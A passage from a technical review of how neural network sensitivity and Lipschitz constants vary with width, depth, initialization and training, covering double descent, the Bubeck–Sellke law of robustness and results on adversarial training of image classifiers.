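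The proof uses the fact that the first layer's weights W₁ and the input x affect the output only through their product, W₁x. For a network with one output, let g be the derivative of the output with respect to this product. The derivative with respect to W₁ has size ‖g‖·‖x‖, and the derivative with respect to x has size at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖, so the size of the input derivative is at most ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ times that of the weight derivative. Replacing ‖x‖ with the shortest length m keeps the inequality true for every example, and adding the derivatives for the other layers only makes the right side larger.

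In the one-unit network a·ReLU(bx) with a = 2, b = 3 and one training example at x = 1, the slope is 6 and the left side is 36/9 = 4. The derivatives with respect to a and b are 3 and 2, so the right side is 9 + 4 = 13, which is also the sharpness calculated earlier for this network. When a network fits its data exactly under half the squared error, the sum of the loss's curvatures over all directions in weight space equals the average squared weight gradient. The link between flatness and sensitivity in the one-unit network therefore also holds for deeper networks, on average over the training data.

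Gamba and colleagues measured this total curvature and found that it, too, peaked near the interpolation threshold. But their theorem relating curvature to sensitivity applies to squared error, and they trained their networks with the usual classification loss. The bound can also be very loose. With a = 0.02 and b = 300, the slope is still 6, but the left side is 0.0004 and the right side is about 90,000.

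The inequality also does not explain why curvature falls as width grows. Gamba and colleagues point to the learning rate η. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 2/η, because each step would overshoot and land farther from the minimum than it started. Their convolutional networks used η = 0.005, so the limit was 400 at every width. A constant limit cannot produce a peak on its own. Wilson suggests instead that flat solutions occupy more volume as parameters are added, so training finds them more easily.

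### Lower bounds on the worst case

Khromov and Singh asked whether the Lipschitz constant itself follows the same curve. They tracked the largest Jacobian norm on the training data as a lower bound and the product of layer norms as an upper bound. Both bounds and the average Jacobian norm peaked near the interpolation threshold in convolutional networks on CIFAR-100.

The table shows the lower bound for six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the bound measured again after an attack has altered each training image to increase the network's loss.

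| Width | Parameters | Largest Jacobian norm | Same, on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 | 140 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 | 658 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 | 739 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 | 173 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 | 129 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 | 102 |

The largest network has 61 times as many parameters as the smallest but a lower sensitivity value. This trend may not continue indefinitely. In fully connected networks of up to 131,072 units, the upper bound and the test loss seemed to start rising again at the largest widths. Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that also falls as parameter count grows, but it doesn't establish whether training finds the smooth solutions that larger networks allow.

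Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is close to the true Lipschitz constant. In a classification problem with 45 points in a plane, they computed the Jacobian norm at a million points across the whole input region. The largest norm was 144, compared with 136 on the training points and an upper bound of 389. For a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, blending pairs of the 1,000 images with the highest norms raised the maximum by less than a factor of two.

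These checks show that the function is not much steeper at the points tested. The planar example covers its whole region, but a million points cannot cover the space of ImageNet images, which has 150,528 dimensions. The attack on the CIFAR-10 images searched for a higher loss, and the points it found may not be the steepest. For large networks, the evidence therefore supports a claim about inputs near the data, but the global constant remains uncertain.

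### Why large upper bounds reveal little

The gap of about 40 orders of magnitude that Khromov and Singh found for ResNet50 comes mostly from multiplying many layer norms. Even before training, the upper bound was around 10²⁷. In the planar example, which used a network with only two hidden layers, the upper bound was less than three times the densely sampled value.

Standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) changed the architecture and constrained the weights to keep the constant bounded throughout training. With 145 million parameters and a bound below 10, their model reached 21% accuracy on internet text. To match an ordinary baseline's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

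A bound this loose shows that the method could not both certify a modest constant and match the baseline at that size, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the model's actual sensitivity.

### Sensitivity grows during training

To simplify the theory of very wide networks, researchers often assume that training barely changes how the function behaves around its starting weights. Khromov and Singh tested how well sensitivity matches this assumption in networks with one hidden layer. They used MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 training signals with 40 values each, designed as a small substitute for handwritten digits. At width 256, the lower bound on sensitivity grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. At width 65,536, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold, so most of the final sensitivity came from training even in the wider network.

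They also derived an upper bound that grows in proportion to the number of training steps, assuming that gradients stay bounded. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) models the growth in more detail, as a random process with a systematic part and fluctuations from the optimizer.

Growth in sensitivity can also help explain the peak in test error. Near the threshold, two networks trained from different random weights tend to give different predictions for the same input. In a version of the MNIST1D experiment trained with squared error, this variance produced most of the double-descent shape, while the error of the averaged prediction barely changed with width. Khromov and Singh proved that the variance is at most a multiple of the squared Lipschitz constants plus a term for disagreement at a fixed reference input. This bound supports the idea that steeper functions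 can disagree more, but it was much larger than the measured variance, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

### Label noise and explicit limits

Novak and colleagues had found higher Jacobian norms in networks trained on random labels. Khromov and Singh argued that label noise raises sensitivity only while the network can fit the noise. Suppose the correct label is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, but all the training labels are random. A model too small to memorize them does best under squared error by predicting about 0 everywhere, and that function has a Lipschitz constant of 0.

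The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 15 network widths and 11 levels of label shuffling from 0% to 100%. At a fixed width, the lower bound on sensitivity rose with the noise, then fell once there was too much noise to memorize. At a fixed noise level, it rose and then fell as width increased, and more noise moved the peak toward wider networks. Among networks trained on fully random labels, the widest were less sensitive than narrower ones closer to the threshold for memorizing the labels, so wide networks can be relatively smooth even when they have learned nothing that generalizes.

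In an experiment on MNIST1D, Khromov and Singh capped the product of layer norms at 10 or at 1, and multiplied the scores by a constant so that the networks could still make confident predictions. This reduced the peak in both the Lipschitz bounds and the test loss. In separate experiments with a 20-layer ResNet, stronger weight decay and dropout lowered the largest Jacobian norm. A network trained with such explicit methods may therefore show little of the implicit effect of width, because these methods already reduce its sensitivity.

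### Why studies of depth disagree

The experiments on width kept depth fixed. Forouzesh and colleagues varied both, and recommended deep, narrow networks over shallow, wide ones because they had lower sensitivity and lower test loss. For a network with M hidden layers of H ReLU units, D inputs, K outputs and weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, they derived the variance of the change in the average output when the input noise has variance σ²:

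S = (D/K) × (H/2)ᴹ × σ².

If Hᴹ stays fixed, (H/2)ᴹ equals a constant divided by 2ᴹ, so the deeper network is less sensitive. For example, one hidden layer of 10,000 units gives 5,000, and two layers of 100 units each give 2,500. But if the width stays at 100, adding a second layer raises the value from 50 to 2,500, so the deeper network is more sensitive.

The experiments on trained networks did not hold parameter count fixed either. A five-layer network with 165 units per layer (roughly 0.6 million parameters) had about the same sensitivity and test loss as a four-layer network with 500 units per layer (more than 2 million), and narrower five-layer networks did better. A smaller, deeper network can therefore match a larger, shallower one, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of adding layers.

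*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the starting weights can also reverse the effect of depth. A random ReLU layer with H inputs and weights of variance v multiplies the average squared size of a small change by about Hv/2. Hv comes from adding H random terms, and the division by 2 comes from half the units being inactive. He initialization sets v = 2/H, so the average squared size stays the same from layer to layer, while LeCun initialization sets v = 1/H, so it halves at every layer.

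Zhu and colleagues measured the average change in output for a random perturbation within a small ball, divided by the ball's radius. For He initialization, they proved that this is at most a constant times

√(L³m/d) × e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d),

where L is the number of layers, m the width, d the number of inputs and o the number of outputs. With d and o fixed, the first term rises with width until m = L³/2 and then falls, if we ignore the constants that the theorem leaves out. The turning point is 32 units for four layers and 500 for ten, so the same increase in width can raise the bound for a deep network and lower it for a shallow one. For LeCun initialization, the whole expression is multiplied by (1/√2)^(L−2), which is 1/16 at ten layers.

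The result assumes lazy training, in which the weights move little relative to their starting size. In experiments on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384, sensitivity rose and then fell as width increased, at all five depths tested from 2 to 10. Sensitivity increased with depth under He initialization and decreased under LeCun initialization. Part of that decrease has little benefit, because a network that shrinks every signal also responds weakly to the differences it needs to learn. Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks with LeCun initialization are hard to train.

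When the starting weights were small enough for training to change them substantially, two-layer networks became steadily less sensitive as width grew. The theorem for this case covers only two-layer networks early in training, so it does not establish how depth affects sensitivity in the case most relevant to networks that learn new features.

### The trend with depth can reverse during training

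Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units each on MNIST1D. For networks with two or more layers, they fitted a line to the logarithm of each sensitivity measure against the logarithm of depth. A slope of s means doubling the depth multiplies the measure by 2ˢ.

| Measure | Slope before training | Slope after training | Effect of doubling depth after training |
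|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound (product of layer norms) | 0.30 | 3.33 | × 10.1 |
| Lower bound (largest Jacobian norm) | −2.52 | 2.03 | × 4.1 |
| Average Jacobian norm | −2.84 | 1.19 | × 2.3 |

Deeper networks were less sensitive on the data before training, but more sensitive after it. The increase after training appeared both on average and at the steepest training point, though its strength depended on the measure. The slopes come from only four depths, one width and one small dataset, so they don't establish a general rule for how sensitivity grows with depth.

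The reversal offers a likely reason for the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues' LeCun results. Zhu and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data, or about 47,000 updates, in a regime where the weights stay close to their starting values. Khromov and Singh allowed between 80,000 and 2.4 million updates, with a higher learning rate, and stopped early only if the gradient became very small. The effect of the starting weights may survive Zhu and colleagues' training but disappear during Khromov and Singh's. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both procedures on the same networks.

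### The same parameter count can describe very different networks

The deepest network in Khromov and Singh's experiment has 40 inputs, five hidden layers of 64 units and 10 outputs. Without biases, it has 19,584 weights, nearly as many as the 19,600 in a network with one hidden layer of 392 units. The next table gives the factor by which the hidden layers multiply the average squared sensitivity before training, using Hv/2 for each layer.

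| Starting weights | One layer of 392 units | Five layers of 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal, v = 1 | 196 | 33,554,432 |
| He, v = 2/H | 1 | 1 |
| LeCun, v = 1/H | 1/2 | 1/32 |

At nearly the same parameter count, the deep network is far more sensitive with standard normal weights, equally sensitive with He initialization, and less sensitive with LeCun initialization. Training can then change which network is more sensitive. A plot of sensitivity against parameter count that mixes depths and initializations would combine these opposing effects, so its average trend would depend on which networks the researchers included.

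Parameter count alone does not determine which side of the interpolation threshold a network is on, because the threshold also depends on the loss. Khromov and Singh place it at about one parameter per training example for the usual classification loss, but at about one per example per class for squared error. With 4,000 examples and 10 classes, the thresholds are therefore about 4,000 and 40,000 parameters, and a network with 12,800 parameters is past the first but short of the second.

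Training set size and the choice of optimizer also affect sensitivity when the architecture is fixed. Khromov and Singh increased the training set for a 256-unit network from 100 to 4,000 examples, and the fitted trend implies that the largest Jacobian norm rose about fourfold. Training the same architecture with Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent gave much higher Lipschitz bounds, even when they compared each network at the end of its own training. The weights also moved farther under Adam.

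### Normalization, residual connections and attention

Batch normalization shows why average and worst-case sensitivity should be treated separately. Forouzesh and colleagues found that it sharply reduced the response of fully connected networks to random input noise. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proved that it can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even without ReLUs or weight matrices that stretch their inputs. The construction works with layers of width two, which add only four weights each, so the constant can also grow exponentially with parameter count.

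The growth comes from rescaling small differences. Suppose two units have the values (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001) on a batch of two inputs. A unit in the next layer that subtracts the second from the first has the values (0, 0.002), which normalization rescales to (0, 1). Swapping 0.001 and −0.001 gives (0, −1), so an input change of about 0.003 becomes an output change of 2. With suitable weights, many layers can turn an exponentially small difference into one of ordinary size.

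Soleymani and colleagues chose the weights to produce this effect, so the theorem does not show that training finds such networks. The theorem also treats a whole batch as the input, whereas image classifiers usually fix the rescaling factors after training. But their experiments support a related prediction. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, noise that added new independent directions to an image's pixel matrix reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise confined to the directions already present.

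The effect of depth is simple to control in residual networks. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) multiplies each block's learned correction by a factor α. Under its assumptions, each block can stretch a small change by at most 1 + Cα, where C does not depend on depth, so K blocks can stretch it by at most (1 + Cα)ᴷ. For C = 0.5 and K = 20, setting α to 1/K instead of 1 reduces this bound from 3,325, the value calculated earlier, to 1.64. With α = 1/K, the bound stays below e^0.5, or about 1.65, at any depth. The paper studies changes that begin in the weights, but the same product of block Jacobians carries an input change through the network.

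Input length also matters for transformers. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reviews a bound on the Lipschitz constant of a single self-attention head for inputs of limited size. The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a text four times as long doubles it, even though the head's weights and parameter count stay the same.

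## From 2020: how many parameters a smooth fit requires

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a small network can fit noisy data only with a steep function. They considered networks with one hidden layer of k units and n training examples, whose inputs are random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions and whose labels are +1 or −1 at random. According to the conjecture, any such network that fits all the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k). This conjectured minimum falls as units are added, whereas the classical view of capacity suggested that larger networks would be more erratic.

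Earlier work had shown that about n/d units are enough to fit the labels. Each unit has about d weights, so this takes roughly n parameters, and the conjecture then puts the Lipschitz constant at √d or more. Keeping it at a fixed value as n and d grow would take about n units, or nd parameters. With n units, a smooth fit is easy to write down:

f(x) = 10y₁·ReLU(x₁·x − 0.9) + … + 10yₙ·ReLU(xₙ·x − 0.9).

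Random points in high dimensions lie far apart, so each unit is active only near its own example, where it outputs exactly the right label. The slope is at most 10.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture in some special cases, such as when n is close to d. They also trained networks to memorize 10,000 random labels, with input dimensions from 10 to 5,000, and recorded the largest gradient across 1,000 random points. As predicted, this gradient stayed roughly constant as d grew in networks with 10,000 units, and grew in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d units. However, sampled gradients give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

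### The theorem and its assumptions

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers deep networks and many other models. It has four main assumptions:

- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that smooth functions are nearly constant on typical inputs. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the distribution.
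- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known.
- The model has p parameters, whose size grows at most polynomially with n and d, and a small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly.
- The model fits the training data below the noise level, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε for some positive ε. Even the best possible predictor has an expected error of σ², so the model must have fitted some of the noise.

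With high probability, every function in the class that fits this well satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. A network with one hidden layer of k units has about kd parameters, which gives back √(n/k). The formal version also requires d to be large relative to L²σ²/ε², a condition that Bubeck and Sellke can drop at the cost of a factor of σ in the bound. Gaussian inputs satisfy isoperimetry, as do uniform inputs on a sphere or a cube, all scaled to a typical length of about 1.

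### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

The proof starts with a single function f, fixed before the data are seen. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with d = 784 and c = 1, and half of the 60,000 labels are +1 and half −1. The mean of f is at least 1 away from at least one of these two values. By isoperimetry, if L = 1, f takes that value at a random input with probability at most 2e^(−392). For L = 8.9 the bound is about 1.4%, and for L = 28 it exceeds 1, so it no longer restricts f.

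Half of the examples, 30,000, have the harder label. A function with L = 1 therefore fits them all with probability at most about e^(−11.7 million). The probability that at least one function in a class of N fits them all is at most N times this, so a fit is likely only if N is at least about e^(11.7 million).

The number of parameters determines how large N can be. If we round each weight to one of 1,000 values, p weights give 1,000^p functions, or about e^(6.9p), so in this example p must be at least 1.7 million. In general, the logarithm of N is p times a logarithmic factor, and the logarithm of the chance that one function fits is about −nd/L². A fit requires the logarithm of N to be at least about nd/L², so, ignoring the logarithmic factor, L must be at least about √(nd/p).

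The noise matters because without it, the correct labeling could be a smooth function in the class, and a small model might fit it perfectly. The factor d comes from isoperimetry. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that isoperimetry improves on a standard bound for functions with bounded outputs only when L is below √(d/c), which is 28 in this example.

The weights must be bounded because otherwise rounding them would leave infinitely many functions to count. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter, which can be as large as 2^(2^d) and selects a function from a list. The network can fit at least three quarters of the random labels on up to 2^d/100 examples, with a Lipschitz constant of only order d^1.5. Its activation function is very contrived, and they left open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction.

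### The bound for a dataset the size of MNIST

The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. The table gives √(nd/p), leaving out the constants, the logarithms and the factor ε/σ.

| Parameters (p) | Parameters per example | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 | 28 |
| 600,000 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 3,000,000 | 50 | 4.0 |
| 47,040,000 | 784 | 1.0 |

Halving the bound requires four times as many parameters. A bound below 1 adds no information, because two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart, so a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere between them.

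For random inputs on a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke showed that for nearly every value on this curve, some model achieves it. The smoothest model places a bump of the right height at each training input and stores all the inputs and labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, or about 47.1 million. A smaller model can first project the inputs onto 50 fixed dimensions, which reduces the storage to about 3 million numbers. The projection shrinks the distances between points to about a quarter of their original size, so the bumps must be about four times as steep, in line with the table.

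Nobody has proved that the values in the table are limits for MNIST. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants. For c = 1, its bound is (ε/512) × √(nd/Q), where Q is p times a logarithm that is always at least 3.9, plus a small term. Even with ε = 1 and only 60,000 parameters, this gives at most 0.03 instead of 28. The theorem establishes how the minimum scales with n, d and p, but the true constant may be much larger.

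The bound is even lower on clean data, where the noise level σ² is small. Since ε cannot exceed σ², the factor ε/σ is at most σ. If σ² is 0.02, this factor is at most 0.14, and the bound for 600,000 parameters falls from 8.9 to about 1.3.

### Comparison with networks trained to resist attack

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). These experiments used adversarial training, which replaces each training image with a version altered to raise the loss. The attack that alters the images, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels in many small steps and keeps each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. For MNIST, the limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

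Mądry and colleagues started with a small convolutional network, with 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and 64 units in a hidden layer, and kept doubling its size. After adversarial training, the smallest networks assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify ordinary images accurately. Larger networks fitted the attacked images increasingly well. Larger networks trained only on ordinary images also resisted a weak one-step attack better, especially when the perturbations were small.

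Mądry and colleagues give a geometric explanation. A simple boundary may separate the training images but still cut through the small cubes of permitted changes around them, and a boundary that avoids all the cubes has to be more complicated.

Bubeck and Sellke read from a graph of these results that accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law's threshold of nd parameters would be 47 million if every pixel counted as a dimension. But images of digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts the threshold between 1 and 10 million. The classical rule of one parameter per example predicts a threshold in the tens of thousands.

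They call this comparison highly speculative and list several problems with it:

- Nobody knows the right effective dimension. Published estimates for MNIST are slightly above 10, but the scale of the data matters too. A sphere of radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r², so 40 dimensions at a radius of 0.2 count as 1,000.
- MNIST has no obvious value of σ². They suggest using the error rate of reasonably good models, a couple of percent.
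- The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, while Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on attacked test images.
- The law measures input changes by their Euclidean length, while the attack limits the change to each pixel.

With this much freedom, the law could have fit a wide range of thresholds, so the rough agreement is weak evidence for it. Also, the smallest networks collapsed in training, but a robust function of that size may still exist.

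By the same reasoning, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model for ImageNet would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, when the networks researchers were training for this purpose had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. The estimate uses 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the roughly 200,000 values in each image, and it is very sensitive to both numbers. The usual ImageNet benchmark has only 1.28 million training images, which lowers the estimate about tenfold. An effective dimension of 40, which Bubeck and Sellke cite from earlier work, would give about 560 million parameters for the full 14 million images, a size that networks had already reached. Later attacks on much larger models are a more direct test of the idea.

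### What the law leaves open

The law sets a minimum sensitivity, and a large network can be far above it. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two kinds of simplified network. Random-feature models, which train only the last layer, remained sensitive at every size. Some models that approximate a network as linear in its weights reached the smoothness the law permits once they had about nd parameters. Extra parameters therefore make a smooth fit possible, but whether the fit is actually smooth depends on the model's architecture and training. The law is consistent with the measured fall in sensitivity beyond the interpolation threshold but does not imply it.

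The law also applies only to the function's steepest point. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Suppose a function has a bump of radius 0.5 and slope 2 around each of 60,000 training points in the 784-dimensional unit ball, and is zero elsewhere. Each bump fills about 10^(−236) of the ball, so the squared slope averages less than 10^(−230) over the whole ball. Measurements of the average Jacobian norm therefore cannot test the law.

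The role of depth is unresolved. For a network with D layers, the general theorem gives a bound of order √(nd/(Dp)). The D appears because a small change in the weights can have a larger effect in a deeper network, so the proof must round the weights more finely. Taken literally, the bound favors depth over width, since going from two layers to eight at the same parameter count halves it. But Bubeck and Sellke can replace D with the logarithm of B if the product of the layer norms, counting norms below 1 as 1, is at most B. Depth then hardly matters as long as the product stays moderate. Even a product of 10⁴⁰ has a natural logarithm of only 92, which lowers the bound by a factor of about 10. For depth to give a real advantage, the product of norms would have to be exponentially larger than the actual Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke knew of no network that fits noisy data this way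 and is as smooth as the weaker bound allows.

The proof counts every function the model can represent, including those that training would never reach, so it does not account for implicit regularization. If gradient descent could reach only a small part of the class, whatever the labels, it would have fewer chances to fit the noise, and the minimum slope could be higher than √(nd/p). Bubeck and Sellke thought regularization would be hard to add to the argument, because their way of counting treats two functions as the same only if they nearly agree at every possible input. They also suspected that some version of the law holds without label noise, but thought proving it would require analyzing the learning algorithm.

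The law applies only to networks that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) in which early stopping helped adversarially trained networks. Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the law. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, the bound depends on s times a logarithm of p, so a compressed network gains at most a logarithmic factor from the size of the original.

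### Unbounded weights and less regular data

The 2021 theorem left open the original conjecture, which allows weights of any size. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and all other continuous piecewise linear activations. A ReLU unit creates a crease in the function along a hyperplane. After merging units that share a crease, we can pick a point on one crease that lies on no other. At that point, the slope across the crease jumps by an amount that depends only on that unit's weights. In a function with Lipschitz constant L, every slope lies between −L and L, so the jump is at most 2L. We can therefore rewrite the network for a smooth function with bounded weights, however large the original ones were, and the counting argument applies again.

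This proof also shows that parameter count overstates a network's effective size. Shmalo obtained a bound that depends only on the number of distinct creases. Splitting one unit into 1,000 copies adds parameters but no creases, so it does not lower the minimum slope needed to fit noise. The argument fails for smooth activations, because two nearly identical units with huge weights of opposite sign can add up to a function with a small slope. The conjecture remains open for these activations at most widths.

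Other work relaxes isoperimetry, which requires the values of smooth functions to be as tightly concentrated as those of a Gaussian. Peter proved that the rate √(nd/p) still holds for distributions with heavier, exponential tails if Q is at most 61n. Since Q is at least 3.9p, this condition allows at most about 16 parameters per example, far fewer than the 784 at which the bound for an MNIST-sized dataset falls to 1. For much larger models, the guarantee weakens to about n√d/p, which falls to 1 at about 1.7 million parameters instead of 47 million. Peter also constructed a distribution for which this weakening actually occurs when Q is far larger than n.

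Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption and allowed any distribution on a bounded region. Their first bound is of order √(n/p), without the factor √d. For 60,000 examples and 600,000 parameters it is 0.32, compared with 8.9 under isoperimetry, and it exceeds 1 only when the model has fewer parameters than examples. The paper presents this result as confirming the 2020 conjecture for bounded weights, but it states the conjecture in terms of p parameters, whereas the original uses k units. Since each unit has about d weights, the bound is weaker than the original conjecture by a factor of √d.

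Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. A lower bound cannot establish this, and they describe overparameterization as necessary but not sufficient. On isoperimetric data in high dimensions, about n parameters are not enough.

Their second bound, of order n^(1/d), applies to every function whose training error is below the noise level, however many parameters it has. As examples accumulate in a bounded region, some get so close together that a function needs a steep slope to fit their different noisy labels. In high dimensions, the examples get closer together extremely slowly. For n = 60,000, n^(1/d) is about 1.01 when d = 784 and about 3 when d = 10. Doubling it at d = 784 would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples.

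Wu and colleagues conclude that too much data can hurt robustness, and suggest reducing the training set when it is very large relative to the dimension. The bound supports this only for models that keep fitting the noise as the data grow. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for some distributions, a model with a fixed Lipschitz constant needs a number of examples exponential in the dimension to predict well, so reducing the training set can make predictions worse.

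### From a smooth fit to robustness on new data

The law concerns functions that fit the training data. Bubeck and Sellke called its relation to robustness on new data a "fantastic open problem." *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using the robust loss, the largest squared error that any input change of length up to ρ can cause.

One of their results shows that a smooth network can still have a gap between training and test robustness. Suppose a network with L = 1 fits every noisy training label exactly, the noise level σ² is 0.04 and ρ is 0.1. An attack can change the output by at most 0.1, so the robust loss on the training data is at most 0.01. On new data, the robust loss is at least as large as the ordinary expected loss, which is at least 0.04 because no function can predict the noise. The gap is therefore at least 0.03.

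More and colleagues then asked whether the minimum Lipschitz constant changes when they take the robust loss into account. Over all smooth functions, the bound has the same order, n^(1/d), that Wu and colleagues found. Over only those functions whose squared robust loss averages at most r, the bound also depends on ρ and √(r/n). Neither result involves the parameter count, because both cover every function with a given Lipschitz constant, whatever model produces it.

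The second bound is informative only if ε exceeds a multiple of n^(−1/d). For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.986, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. The result does not constrain networks trained on datasets of realistic size unless the effective dimension of the data is very small.

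## From 2021: whether larger models withstand deliberate attack

The law of robustness allows a larger network to be smoother, but only experiments can show whether larger networks are smoother once trained. Mądry and colleagues had found that small networks could not fit attacked images, and many researchers concluded that adversarial training needs very wide networks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that the benefit of width depends on how the training is tuned. They trained their networks on attacked images. Networks trained only on ordinary images give very different results, so they need separate treatment.

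### Wider networks trained on attacked images

Robust accuracy depends on natural accuracy and perturbation stability, which Wu and colleagues measured separately. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly. Perturbation stability is the share of images whose predicted label, right or wrong, does not change under attack.

The training loss was the ordinary loss plus λ times the extra loss that an attack can cause, so a larger λ favors stability over natural accuracy. Adversarial training of wide networks takes a lot of compute, and researchers often chose λ on a small network and reused it on a large one. Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at three widths and with several values of λ. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The table shows their results for TRADES, a common variant of adversarial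 training.

| Width factor | Natural accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust accuracy, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 9 | 48.0% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 12 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 18 | 56.4% |

With λ fixed at 6, making the network five times as wide added almost 7 points of robust accuracy, but then doubling the width added nothing. With the best λ for each width, the widest network was the most robust, but it beat the middle one by only 0.8 points with about four times as many parameters. On CIFAR-100, raising λ from 6 to 18 improved the widest network from 30.5% to 33.0%.

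Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are less stable and need a larger λ to compensate. Their figures for TRADES suggest a milder conclusion. A wrong label that survives the attack also counts as stable, and most do survive. At λ = 6, the narrowest network mislabeled 23.7% of the images, and 21.5% of all images had a stable wrong label. For the widest network, these figures were 15.1% and 13.1%. Among correctly labeled images, the stable share was about the same, at 63% for the narrowest network and 64% for the widest. The widest network was therefore less stable overall because it made fewer mistakes.

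Widening the network did more harm under the original form of adversarial training, which corresponds to λ = 1. In that setting, the attack succeeded on 38% of the images that the narrowest network had labeled correctly and on 41% of those the widest had.

To explain the loss of stability, Wu and colleagues derived a bound on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It grows with the square root of width times depth, so a network ten times as wide has a bound about 3.2 times as high. The bound assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values, and it doesn't show that the gradients grow. Zhu and colleagues' bound on average sensitivity, which also assumes that the weights barely move, eventually falls with width. Measurements taken during adversarial training are better evidence. The largest gradients found during the attacks were generally higher in wider networks,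 although these gradients also depend on the network's confidence.

### Shape, data and the leaderboard

Robustness also depends on where a network has its parameters. Huang and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* that more parameters do not necessarily make an adversarially trained network more robust. Reducing the capacity of the last group of layers could improve robustness.

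Extra data can improve robustness more than extra width. Wu and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that a public leaderboard uses as its standard. A 34-layer network of width 10 trained with TRADES had scored 53.1%, and adjusting λ automatically during training raised this to 54.7%. With additional unlabeled images, a 28-layer network of the same width reached 60.0%. Doubling that network's width, which roughly quadruples the parameter count, raised the score to 61.8%. The extra images therefore added about 5 points and the extra parameters less than 2, though the first comparison also changes the depth slightly.

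Larger experiments show the same diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained residual networks on large sets of synthetic images, as reviewed in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025). Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with both model size and dataset size, but the trend leveled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. On ImageNet, according to the same review, larger models generally had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Size therefore usually helps somewhat when models train on attacked images, as long as the training is adjusted for model size.

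### Normally trained models: two conflicting results

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly labeled images that a model mislabels after the image has changed. Averaged over six categories of change, it followed

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(p),

in percent. The formula gives 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion, which looks like strong evidence that size protects against attack.

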